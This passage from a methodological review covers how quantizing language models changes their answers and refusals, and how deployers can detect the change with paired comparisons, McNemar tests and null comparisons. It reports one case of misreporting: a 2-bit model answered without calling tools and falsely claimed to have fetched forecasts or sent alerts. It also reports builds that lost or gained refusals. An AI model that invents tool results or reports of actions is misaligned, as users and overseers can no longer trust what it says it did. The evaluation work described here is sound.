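Qwen2.5-7B lost about one point overall and nearly thirteen in the hard case. Phi-3.5-mini's overall score rose, probably because the 4-bit build did better when the changing values were numbers. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati picked the hard cases to keep each model's scores away from zero and perfect, but a regression over all difficulty levels also showed a loss at 4 bits. The result may not apply to other 4-bit methods. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati cite Mekala and colleagues as finding that NF4 was among the worst formats for retrieval from long texts. The INT4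 builds in the Llama study, however, lost less than two points on RULER.

Tool use seems to survive moderate quantization but fail abruptly when quantization goes further. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models on 67 tasks. The requests were mostly in Polish, and the weather tools had English names. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GGUF builds passed at each nominal bit width.

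| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 81 | 84 | 75 | 54 | 72 | 4 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 45 | 46 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 15 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19 | 18 | 10 | 22 | 22 | 1 |

All three models collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. Bielik-11B's low score at 4 bits is harder to interpret, because the model did better at 3 bits. The differences from the neighbouring bit widths were no longer significant after Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of tests. The study had no 16-bit baseline, so it can't show how much the models had already lost at 8 bits.

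The two Bielik models failed in different ways at 2 bits. The smaller one's typical failed attempt took four steps and about 9,100 tokens. The larger one gave a final answer at the first step, without calling any tool, in 37 of its 64 failures. In 36 of those, it reported a temperature or forecast that no tool had produced, or an alert that no tool had sent. Falsely reporting that an alert has gone out is arguably a safety failure, but it lowers the pass rate no more than a badly formatted answer does.

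Prejzner cites two studies that give indirect evidence on reasoning and on languages other than English. In the first, which tested reasoning models, 4-bit weights were nearly lossless and lower bit widths did more damage on harder tasks. In the second, Marchisio and colleagues found that quantization harms other languages more than English, especially those in non-Latin scripts, and that automatic measures understated the damage human raters saw.

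### How equal scores can hide changed answers

When an evaluator labels answers right or wrong, a flip is either a loss (the original was right and the build is wrong) or a gain (the reverse). With *b* losses and *c* gains on *n* questions:

net change in accuracy = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

The flip rate counts both the answers that quantization turns from right to wrong and those it turns from wrong to right, which cancel out in the net change in accuracy. In one public comparison of 198 questions, a 4-bit build of a 7-billion-parameter model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed. Its accuracy was the same as the original's, but its flip rate was 34%.

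That example comes from Singh's survey, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026). Singh credits the flip measure to Dutta and colleagues, whose *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that a compressed model can match the original's accuracy while changing many individual answers. The survey covers 1,707 comparisons, each comparing an original model with a build of it on one task, for models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The data came from public files that record the result on each question.

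The median flip rate was 12.0%, about 5.4 times the median net change of 2.2 points. The median of the ratios for individual comparisons was 3.85, excluding comparisons with no net change. The build and the original had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some answers still flipped in 128 of these, and half of the 145 had flip rates above 7%.

Most of the comparisons come from a public leaderboard and cover volunteers' builds of 2023-era models. The other 309 cover one company's newer builds of Llama 3.1. The median flip rate was 4.8% for the company's builds and 13.7% for the leaderboard builds. Neither group is representative, because people chose which models to submit to the leaderboard and the company evaluated its own builds.

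The ratio of about five depends on the number of questions in the test. Suppose 12% of answers flip and each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A test of 200 questions would have 24 flips, and chance alone would typically move the score by about 2.4 points, a fifth of the flip rate. With 2,000 questions, chance would move it by only about 0.8 points, so the ratio would be about fifteen even though the same share of answers flipped. Kübler and colleagues (2026) provide a statistical test for the separate question of whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance allows.

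*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much two models with equal accuracy can differ in which questions they answer correctly. It defines correctness agreement as the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If both models have an accuracy of 60%, their agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The flip rate, which is the share of questions that only one of the models answers correctly, is twice the gap between accuracy and agreement, so it can range from 0% to 80%.

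Their measurements are less reliable than this calculation. They take their highest agreement score, 68.2%, to mean that 31.8% of decisions flipped, but that 31.8% includes questions that both models got wrong. Given the two models' accuracies, 80.8% and 71.0%, the score implies a flip rate of about 15%. The baselines also seem to have a problem. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits, then stayed between 64% and 65% down to 3 bits. Damage from rounding should grow as the number of bits falls, so a difference in test set-up more likely caused the first drop.

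Right-or-wrong labels miss changes where both models are wrong but give different wrong answers. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026), a study of automated program repair, describes earlier work on image classifiers that also counted these cases. Such differences can matter for safety. If the original fails a tool task with a formatting error and the build fails it by falsely claiming to have sent an alert, the score stays the same and no flip is recorded.

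A high flip rate doesn't by itself indicate harm. The earlier studies of narrow decisions found that flips occur mostly where the original model was unsure, and a user may not care which of two doubtful answers the model gives. But an unchanged capability score doesn't guarantee that a quantized build is effectively the same model as the original, so it can't replace a test of refusals.

### Testing the shortcut from quality to safety

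Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* tests whether quality tracks safety well enough to be useful in practice, even if equal scores can hide changes. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, built from six models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model has GGUF versions ranging from its highest available precision down to 2 bits, and the audit also includes five AWQ and six GPTQ builds.

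Every version answered the same prompts. The quality measures were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a reply with a reference text, and a coherence score. The safety tests covered refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Someone who tested safety only when quality had dropped would probably approve such a build. Nine of the 45 quantized builds met the definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds.

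| Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

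In each of the 22 higher-bit GGUF builds, from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points according to the judge, compared with as much as 8.2 points among the Q3_K_S builds and 16.4 among the Q2_K builds. A deployer who checked only quality would rarely have missed a large loss of refusals in those 22 builds, but only because refusals hardly changed. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of checks. The refusal test used only about 100 prompts per build, too few to rule out a true change somewhat larger than 3 points.

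It is less clear that quantization caused the largest losses. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program and made the AWQ and GPTQ builds with others, so differences in software or prompt formatting could account for part of the gap. Such differences would help explain why one model's BERTScore rose by 8 points at 4 bits, which would be a surprising effect of rounding, and why two quite different methods changed Llama 3.2 1B by nearly the same amounts. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B also showed no comparable collapse, although on different prompts.

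This doubt weakens the case against AWQ and GPTQ more than the case against the shortcut of judging safety by capability scores. Whatever made these builds stop refusing, their quality scores did not reflect the change. Studies using other measures also found that the shortcut fails. Mistral-7B's perplexity hardly rose when cache quantization weakened its refusals, and Kaya found that likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts text, did not predict changes in refusal.

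### Why a correlation across models can mislead

Data pooled from several models can show a general relationship, for instance that builds with higher quality scores tend to refuse more, even when it is false for some of those models. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Build | Quality score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8-bit | 80 | 95% |
| A | 4-bit | 78 | 90% |
| A | 2-bit | 76 | 85% |
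| B | 8-bit | 60 | 60% |
| B | 4-bit | 58 | 65% |
| B | 2-bit | 56 | 70% |

Across all six builds, quality and refusal have a correlation of 0.94, because model A is better than model B on both. Within model B, however, refusals rise as quality falls, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation would therefore mislead a deployer choosing between builds of model B.

In the audit, all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. BERTScore, for example, rose as refusals rose in three models and fell as refusals rose in the other three. This shows that the pooled correlations are unsafe to use, but not that the relationship truly reverses from model to model. Each model had fewer than ten builds, so the sign of its correlation could easily be chance. If quality and refusal were unrelated, all six models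 would have the same sign only about 3% of the time.

### Can a cheaper check replace the safety test?

Kadadekar also proposes a screening index based on how a model words its refusals. An original model tends to open most refusals with the same few phrases, while the builds that lost refusals used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals. The index combines four measures: the share of replies with the most common opening, the number of distinct openings, how evenly the replies are spread among them, and the average length of a refusal.

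With a cut-off of 0.10, the index flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and it rated 23 of the 45 builds as low risk. But Kadadekar set the weights and the cut-off using the same 45 builds. He repeated the calculation with each build left out in turn and got the same result, though this didn't test the choice of measures or the cut-off on new data. Even setting that problem aside, flagging all ten cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. He recommends recalibrating the index before using it on other models or software.

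The index also saves little work, because computing it requires both models' replies to a set of harmful requests, which are most of what a deployer needs to compare refusals directly. It could help a deployer decide which builds need a larger test, but a low score doesn't show that a build is safe. Measurements inside the models were no better at distinguishing harmless builds from dangerous ones. Quantization error was 1.39 times as large in neurons associated with safety as in others, in both harmless and dangerous builds.

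The audit is the work of one author and covers only small models, single-turn prompts and English. Language models supplied the main safety labels, and the measured refusal rate depended heavily on the counting method. For one Mistral build, phrase matching gave a rate 65 percentage points away from the one based on the judge's labels. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of replies, and its labels did not change the list of dangerous builds, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

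### When refusals rise

The shortcut can also lead a deployer to wrongly reject a build. A fall in capability is a good reason to check a build's safety, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B did lose quality and refuse less often. But a weaker model isn't always less safe. Rejecting a build as unsafe because it lost a few points in mathematics would be unnecessarily restrictive, unless a direct test also found a loss of safety.

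A build that refuses more harmful requests isn't necessarily safer, as Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 3B showed. Kadadekar labels a build as over-refusing if its quality falls by at least 5 points while its refusals rise by at least 5 points. That rule can identify builds that refuse more because they are generally worse, but it can't detect over-refusal in a build whose quality falls by less than 5 points. To detect over-refusal in those builds, the deployer has to run both the original and quantized models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

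## How does a paired comparison work?

A *paired comparison* gives the original model and the quantized build the same prompts and compares their replies prompt by prompt. For refusals, it usually gives a more precise estimate from the same number of replies than measuring each model's refusal rate and subtracting. It also shows which replies changed.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a deployer sends 1,000 harmful prompts to both models, and a judge labels each reply as a refusal or not. Each prompt then falls into one of four cells, depending on which models refused. These counts are invented.

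| | Build refuses | Build does not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 922 | 28 | 950 |
| Original does not refuse | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

The original refuses 95.0% of the prompts and the build 94.2%, a shift of −0.8 points. The labels flipped on 48 prompts, a flip rate of 4.8%. Of those flips, 28 were in the harmful direction (the build stopped refusing), which is 58.3%. The three figures are connected:

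shift = flip rate × (1 − 2 × harmful share)

### Why only the flips carry information about the shift

Let *a* be the number of prompts that both models refuse, *b* the number that only the original refuses, *c* the number that only the build refuses, and *N* the total. Then:

original's refusal rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*

build's refusal rate = (*a* + *c*) / *N*

The shift in refusal rate has the same formula as a net change in accuracy, (*c* − *b*) / *N*. The 922 prompts that both models refuse add equally to both rates, so they cancel, and the 30 that neither refuses add nothing. Which model refuses more therefore depends only on the 28 and 20 prompts that just one model refuses.

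The other prompts still affect the size of the shift, because they count towards *N*. *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Kartsonaki and Cox, 2020) notes that statisticians have often been uneasy about discarding pairs that agree, especially when there are many of them. That unease is reasonable if the question is how much the model changed. If the same 48 flips had come from 100,000 prompts, the evidence about direction would be the same, but the shift would be only −0.008 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.022 to +0.006. A deployer therefore needs the total number of prompts as well as the two flip counts.

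### How pairing narrows the interval

We can find the uncertainty of the shift by scoring each prompt −1 if the build lost a refusal, +1 if it gained one and 0 if nothing changed. The shift *s* is the average score. A squared score is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so the average squared score is the flip rate *f*. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, or *f* − *s*², which gives the paired formula below. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) derives this formula for comparisons of 16-bit and 4-bit models. The unpaired formula uses only the two refusal rates, *p* for the original and *q* for the build.

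paired variance of the shift = (*f* − *s*²) / *N*

unpaired variance of the shift = [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / *N*

| Worked example | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Variance × *N* | 0.0479 | 0.1021 |
| Standard error (square root of the variance) | 0.69 points | 1.01 points |
| 95% interval (shift ± 1.96 standard errors) | −2.2 to +0.6 | −2.8 to +1.2 |

A deployer who thinks a 2.5-point fall would matter can rule it out with the paired interval but not with the unpaired one. Separate samples would need about 2,130 prompts per model, instead of 1,000, to give the same precision.

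The two variances differ by twice the covariance, which measures how much the two models tend to refuse the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain in precision this way and calls it "free" because it requires no extra replies. If a sample happens to contain many prompts that are hard to recognise as harmful, both refusal rates fall, and subtracting one from the other removes most of this shared error. The unpaired formula treats the error as independent for each model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general practice.

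Pairing helps more when the models agree more closely. If their refusals were unrelated, refusal rates of 95.0% and 94.2% would produce flips on 10.2% of prompts, and pairing would gain nothing. With flips on 4.8% of prompts, pairing cuts the variance by about half. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured this effect for image classifiers. The paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance when the images had digital corruptions, but nearly equal to it under the most extreme alterations. By analogy, pairing should help most with mild quantization, where shifts are small and precision matters most.

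A paired comparison requires a record of each reply. Zhuang and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of four models on four benchmarks, with 500 questions for each comparison, but did not keep the results for individual questions. The largest change they found was a 3.2-point drop in accuracy. If 5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, the 95% interval would be −5.1 to −1.3, which is good evidence of a loss. If 20% flipped, it would be −7.1 to +0.7, which is inconclusive. The two accuracy scores don't show how many answers flipped, so we can't tell from them which interval is right.

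### McNemar's test as a series of coin tosses

If a build refuses as often as its original, its flips should behave like tosses of a fair coin, with a gained refusal as likely as a lost one. McNemar (1947) used this idea in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* to test whether two rates measured on the same cases differ.

In the worked example, 48 tosses came up "harmful" 28 times. The exact one-sided p-value is the probability that a fair coin does so at least that often:

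p = [C(48, 28) + C(48, 29) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.16

C(48, 28) is the number of ways to choose which 28 of the 48 tosses are harmful. A fair coin would produce 28 or more harmful tosses about one time in six, so the result is not significant.

This one-sided test counts only splits in the harmful direction. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction too would double the p-value to 0.31. A deployer should choose the direction before seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate table of results on harmless prompts.

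The exact test is conservative when there are few flips. Four flips, all harmful, give a p-value of 1/16, or 0.063, so a result needs at least five flips to be significant at the 5% level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the false-alarm rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate averaged only 2.0%, below the 5% limit, and the test lost power as a result. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed count from the p-value. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

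If eight of ten flips are harmful, the one-sided p-value is 0.055 with the exact test and 0.033 with mid-p. The exact test is overly conservative, which makes it more likely to miss real harm, so mid-p seems a better default for a small safety set. In the worked example, mid-p lowers the p-value only to 0.13.

Prejzner's tool-use tests show that a small sample can reveal a large change but leave a smaller one uncertain. With Bielik-Minitron-7B, going from 8 to 4 bits turned 4 of 67 tasks from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. The two-sided p-value was 0.39, and the 95% interval for the change in the pass rate runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points. Performance collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, with 21 losses and no gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, all 21 changes would be losses only about once in two million attempts.

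The test treats prompts as independent, like coin tosses, but they often aren't. A jailbreak set may contain hundreds of requests built from a handful of templates. If quantization weakens the model's resistance to one template, many prompts may flip together, and the test would count each as separate evidence. After Prejzner removed the near-duplicate tasks, the drop from 3 to 2 bits still produced 16 losses and no gains.

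A more general remedy is the clustered standard error, which treats each group of related prompts as one unit to the extent that their results move together. To calculate it for the shift, Miller's formula sums each group's deviations from the average shift before squaring, so deviations in the same direction produce a larger standard error. In his data on single models, accounting for the groups roughly doubled the standard error on mathematics problems translated into several languages and tripled it on a reading test with many questions per passage.

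### What the method finds in quantized models

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied the exact one-sided test to quantized models at Amazon. Their six benchmarks contain 25,282 items and cover reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. For the 70B model, they left out the mathematics set because of a problem reading its answers, which left 20,282 items. The table shows some of the comparisons, which count right answers instead of refusals.

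| Build | Flip rate | Answers lost / gained | Shift in points | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 | 8.71% | 1,095 / 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 9.03% | 1,241 / 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, W4A16 | 12.63% | 1,816 / 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, W8A8 | 4.18% | 485 / 362 | −0.61 | 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 4.18% | 453 / 395 | −0.29 | 0.03 |
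| Mistral Small 24B, W4A16 | 10.64% | 1,454 / 1,235 | −0.87 | 0.00001 |

The first two rows have nearly the same flip rate but lead to opposite conclusions. In the FP8 build, losses and gains cancelled out. In the cache build, which kept 16-bit weights but used 8-bit floating point for the key-value cache and attention, 54.4% of the flips were losses. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split that uneven would almost never occur by chance among more than 2,000 flips.

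The paired 95% interval for the cache build runs from about −1.2 to −0.4 points. Treating the two scores as independent would widen it to −1.6 to +0.1, which includes zero. Pairing reduced the variance to less than a fifth of its unpaired value. It barely reduced the variance for a 4-bit build of the 70B model, because that build and the original no longer agreed on much. The build's accuracy had fallen from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a software bug.

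Kübler and colleagues use these results to argue against fixed thresholds. They applied two from Dutta and colleagues' work on flips. The first counts a build as degraded if its accuracy fell by more than 2 points, and the second if at least 5% of its answers flipped. The first rule misses the cache build's loss, and the second flags the FP8 build, which lost no accuracy. Neither flags the 70B W8A8 build, which lost 0.61 points. They add that a flip rate has no natural baseline, because even changes that should have no effect, such as a rerun, cause some flips. If nothing has got worse, the expected share of losses among the flips is always 50%.

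This is a good argument against using the flip rate to measure lost accuracy, but individual flips can still be harmful. The test gives every flip the same weight, so a build that starts helping with 20 requests about weapons and starts refusing 20 requests for crude jokes has a shift of zero. A deployer should therefore read the flipped replies even when the losses and gains balance.

The results in the table are also precise because they come from far more items than most refusal tests use. With the same proportions in a sample of 1,000, the cache build would have had about 49 losses and 41 gains, with a p-value of about 0.23. That is similar to the worked example, whose shift is almost the same size.

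### Combining several test sets

A safety evaluation usually contains several sets of prompts, such as plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and deceptive requests. Testing each set separately raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 26% for six independent tests at the 5% level. Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to get a single p-value.

- **Pooled:** add up the losses and gains from all the sets and run one coin-toss test on the totals.
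- **Largest drop:** calculate (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) for each set and keep the highest value. Then simulate fair coin tosses for the flips in every set, many times over, and count how often the highest simulated value is at least as large.
- **Fisher's method:** calculate a p-value for each set, add up their natural logarithms and multiply by −2. If no set got worse, the result follows a known distribution (chi-squared, with two degrees of freedom per set), so unusually large values are evidence of a loss somewhere.

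In simulations with 1 to 20 sets and a flip rate of 10%, all three methods kept false alarms to about 5% or less. When 52% of the flips in every set were harmful, a loss of 0.4 points in each, the pooled test detected the loss most often. When 58% of the flips in one set were harmful, a loss of 1.6 points in that set, and the other sets hadn't changed, the largest-drop test detected the loss most often. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases.

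The methods gave conflicting results for a build of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The p-values below for individual benchmarks can be calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Items | Lost / gained | Shift in points | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 5,761 | 79 / 83 | +0.1 | 0.65 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 1,192 | 17 / 4 | −1.1 | 0.004 |
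| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 30 / 26 | −0.7 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 / 270 | −0.7 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 12,032 | 138 / 163 | +0.2 | 0.93 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 10 / 3 | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| All six, pooled | 25,282 | 577 / 549 | −0.1 | 0.21 |

The pooled p-value is 0.21, but the largest-drop test gives 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. The 21 flips on GPQA are a small share of the 1,126 in the pooled test, while the largest-drop test depends entirely on them. The GPQA drop may still be due to chance. The original model answered only 28.6% of the GPQA questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and a 4-bit build of the same model showed no significant loss on them (49 correct answers lost, 42 gained). If rounding to 8 bits had damaged this ability, rounding to 4 bits should have damaged it more.

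Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a build if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. With 17 comparisons in the main experiments, one or two false alarms would not be surprising. That may be acceptable for screening, because a flagged build can go on to a larger test. A deployer who instead rejects every flagged build would impose more unnecessary restrictions.

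For safety, the choice of test should depend on which failure the deployer fears most. Pooling is the most sensitive test for refusals that have weakened everywhere. The largest-drop test is better if the fear is that the build has lost its refusals on one dangerous subject, because a large set of ordinary prompts can hide that loss in a pooled result. Unlike the pooled result, the largest-drop and Fisher results depend on how the evaluator divides the prompts, so the deployer should fix the division before the test.

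Correct responses to harmful and harmless prompts should always be counted separately. A build that refuses more of everything would do better on the harmful prompts and worse on the harmless ones, and in a pooled count the two changes could cancel out.

### Graded scores and repeated replies

Some judges rate the harmfulness of a reply on a scale instead of labelling it as a refusal or not. Converting the ratings to two labels throws information away, since a change from 0.1 to 0.9 counts the same as one from 0.49 to 0.51. For such scores, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. If quantization made no difference, swapping the two models' scores on any prompt would be harmless, and swapping them only reverses the sign of the difference. The test therefore:

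1. calculates the difference between the two scores on each prompt, and the average difference;
2. reverses the sign of each difference at random and calculates the average again;
3. repeats this *m* times and counts the *k* random averages at least as large as the real one.

The permutation test's p-value is (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1). On scores with only two values, it was within 0.001 of the coin-toss test's p-value. The permutation test was more sensitive on graded scores. In a truthfulness test that scored how closely each answer matched a correct one, the 4-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 59.2 to 55.3. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001 for this drop, while the coin-toss test gave 0.04 after the scores were split into pass and fail at 0.5.

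Repeated replies to the same prompt need the same treatment. Suppose the deployer in the worked example ran every prompt ten times at temperature zero and got the same labels each time. Counting every run separately would give 280 losses and 200 gains, and the p-value would fall from 0.16 to about 0.0002 even though the repeats added no information. The deployer should instead average the labels for each prompt and run the permutation test on the 1,000 averages. Kübler and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, which answered every question 24 times. The test found no significant loss from an 8-bit cache (0.16 points, p = 0.39), but it clearly detected the 7-point loss from limiting the model's context to 32,000 tokens.

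Anyone using ready-made software should check how it handles repeats. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, the guide to a tool based on the same method, describes pairing results by problem and repeat before running the exact test. If the tool doesn't also group repeats of the same problem, its p-values could be too small when each problem is run several times. The tool's default tolerance is a 5-point drop, which would be generous for refusals of dangerous requests, but users can lower it.

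### Dropping prompts that never flip

The coin-toss test uses only *b* and *c*, so removing prompts that don't flip leaves its p-value unchanged. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip, which saves computing time when many builds need testing. To find such prompts, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions ten times with some random sampling. On 5,604 questions, the model was right every time or wrong every time. Removing those questions cut the set to just over half its length but kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit build and 89% of those in the 8-bit cache build.

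Trimming a safety set this way has two drawbacks. First, the shift no longer describes the original set of prompts. Suppose a deployer cut the 1,000 prompts in the worked example to 200 and kept all 48 flips. The p-value would still be 0.16, but the shift would grow from −0.8 to −4.0 points. If the deployer compared that figure with a limit meant for the full set, they would reject an acceptable build.

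Trimming can also mislead in the opposite direction, by giving false reassurance. The 4-bit build changed its result on 356 of the questions that supposedly "never flip." In a safety set, most of the removed prompts would be ones the original refuses every time, so a flip on those prompts can only be a lost refusal. Suppose 800 of the removed prompts were of this kind and the build failed to refuse 1% of them. The trimmed test would miss those eight losses. Adding them to the worked example would make the count 36 losses to 20 gains, double the shift to −1.6 points and lower the p-value to about 0.02.

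These losses may also matter most, since a model probably refuses the most flagrant requests most consistently. A trimmed set is reasonable for choosing among many candidate builds, but the deployer should run the full set on the chosen build before release.

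## How much do results move for reasons other than quantization?

A paired comparison shows how often two sets of labels differ, but rounding the weights is only one possible cause. Labels can also change with the hardware, the random choice of tokens, the calibration text and the judge. Some of these flip about as many labels as 4-bit quantization does. The flips often cancel out and leave the overall rate almost unchanged, but a different scoring rule can move it by tens of percentage points.

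A *null comparison* measures how much results move for reasons other than quantization. The deployer runs the same paired test on a change that should have no effect, such as a second run of the original model, and records how many labels flip and how far the rate moves.

### Hardware and software

Kübler and colleagues ran four null comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the weights at 16 bits and using the same 25,282 benchmark items as for their quantized builds.

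| Change | Flip rate | Shift in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| Different program for running the model | 2.76% | +0.08 |
| One graphics processor instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| Older processors (A100 instead of H100) | 2.73% | +0.14 |

None of these shifts was significant. Individual benchmarks shifted more. On MuSR, which has 756 questions, the A100 run scored 0.53 points higher than the baseline, a net gain of four correct answers.

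The flips happen because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. Then (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The program, the number of processors and the other requests in the same batch can all change the order, and the resulting difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs.

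Some set-ups produce the same output on every run. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models on a single desktop-class chip, and every new reply matched the original. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, however, found variation after sending 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using software that processes prompts in batches. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

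With a flip rate of 2.5% and no true change, chance would usually move the measured rate by up to 1.0 percentage point in either direction on 1,000 prompts and 2.2 points on 200. A change of hardware alone could therefore cause a one-point fall on 1,000 prompts. Models that reason at length may be even less stable. Kübler and colleagues cite a finding by Yuan and colleagues that accuracy differed by up to 9% between runs of reasoning models that should have been equivalent.

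### 8-bit builds as a null comparison

Kaya used 8-bit builds to test how labels respond to a very small change in the weights, which rerunning the original doesn't show. These builds gave ordinary text almost exactly the same probability as the originals did. The table shows results on 562 harmful requests where the reply had already begun to comply.

| Model | 8-bit: flip rate | 8-bit: shift in points | 4-bit: flip rate | 4-bit: shift in points |
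|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

No 8-bit shift in the table was significant, although most of the 8-bit models' replies were worded differently from the originals'. The 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had nearly the same flip rate, but only Qwen2.5-3B shifted. Llama-3.2-3B didn't shift because it had 52 flips in each direction.

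Nearly a fifth of the decisions flipped at 4 bits, and about half as many flipped at 8 bits, even though 8-bit compression is nearly lossless. A 4-bit result is therefore hard to interpret without an 8-bit one beside it, because an evaluator might attribute every flip to damage from quantization. These rates probably overstate how often decisions flip in ordinary use, because a reply that has already started to comply leaves the model close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

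An 8-bit build is an imperfect null comparison because quantizing to 8 bits still changes the weights. Kaya's 8-bit llama.cpp build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than the original model (p = 0.027). The difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and an 8-bit build made with other software showed no significant shift on the same prompts. But a deployer who ran only the first comparison might have blamed the test set-up for a chance result, or concluded that 8-bit builds are safer.

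### Random sampling

At temperatures above zero, a random seed determines which tokens the model samples, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen ran every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures and had a judge label each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five replies did not all get the same label.

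| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

These figures are not comparable with the flip rates in a paired comparison, because a difference is more likely among five replies than between two. If a model complies with a prompt 20% of the time, two replies differ 32% of the time, but at least two of five differ 67% of the time. The three-way labels also add flips. Across all temperatures and models, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

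Results also depend on the choice of prompts. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89.3% falling below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen assigned these categories afterwards by keyword, so they are rough, but a test set with many copyright requests will probably produce more flips than one about self-harm.

Prasad and Pal report higher decision instability in the most vulnerable of their nine models, reaching 53.0% at temperature 1.0. Average attack success changed only modestly. They found no general tendency for quantization and high temperature to worsen each other's effects.

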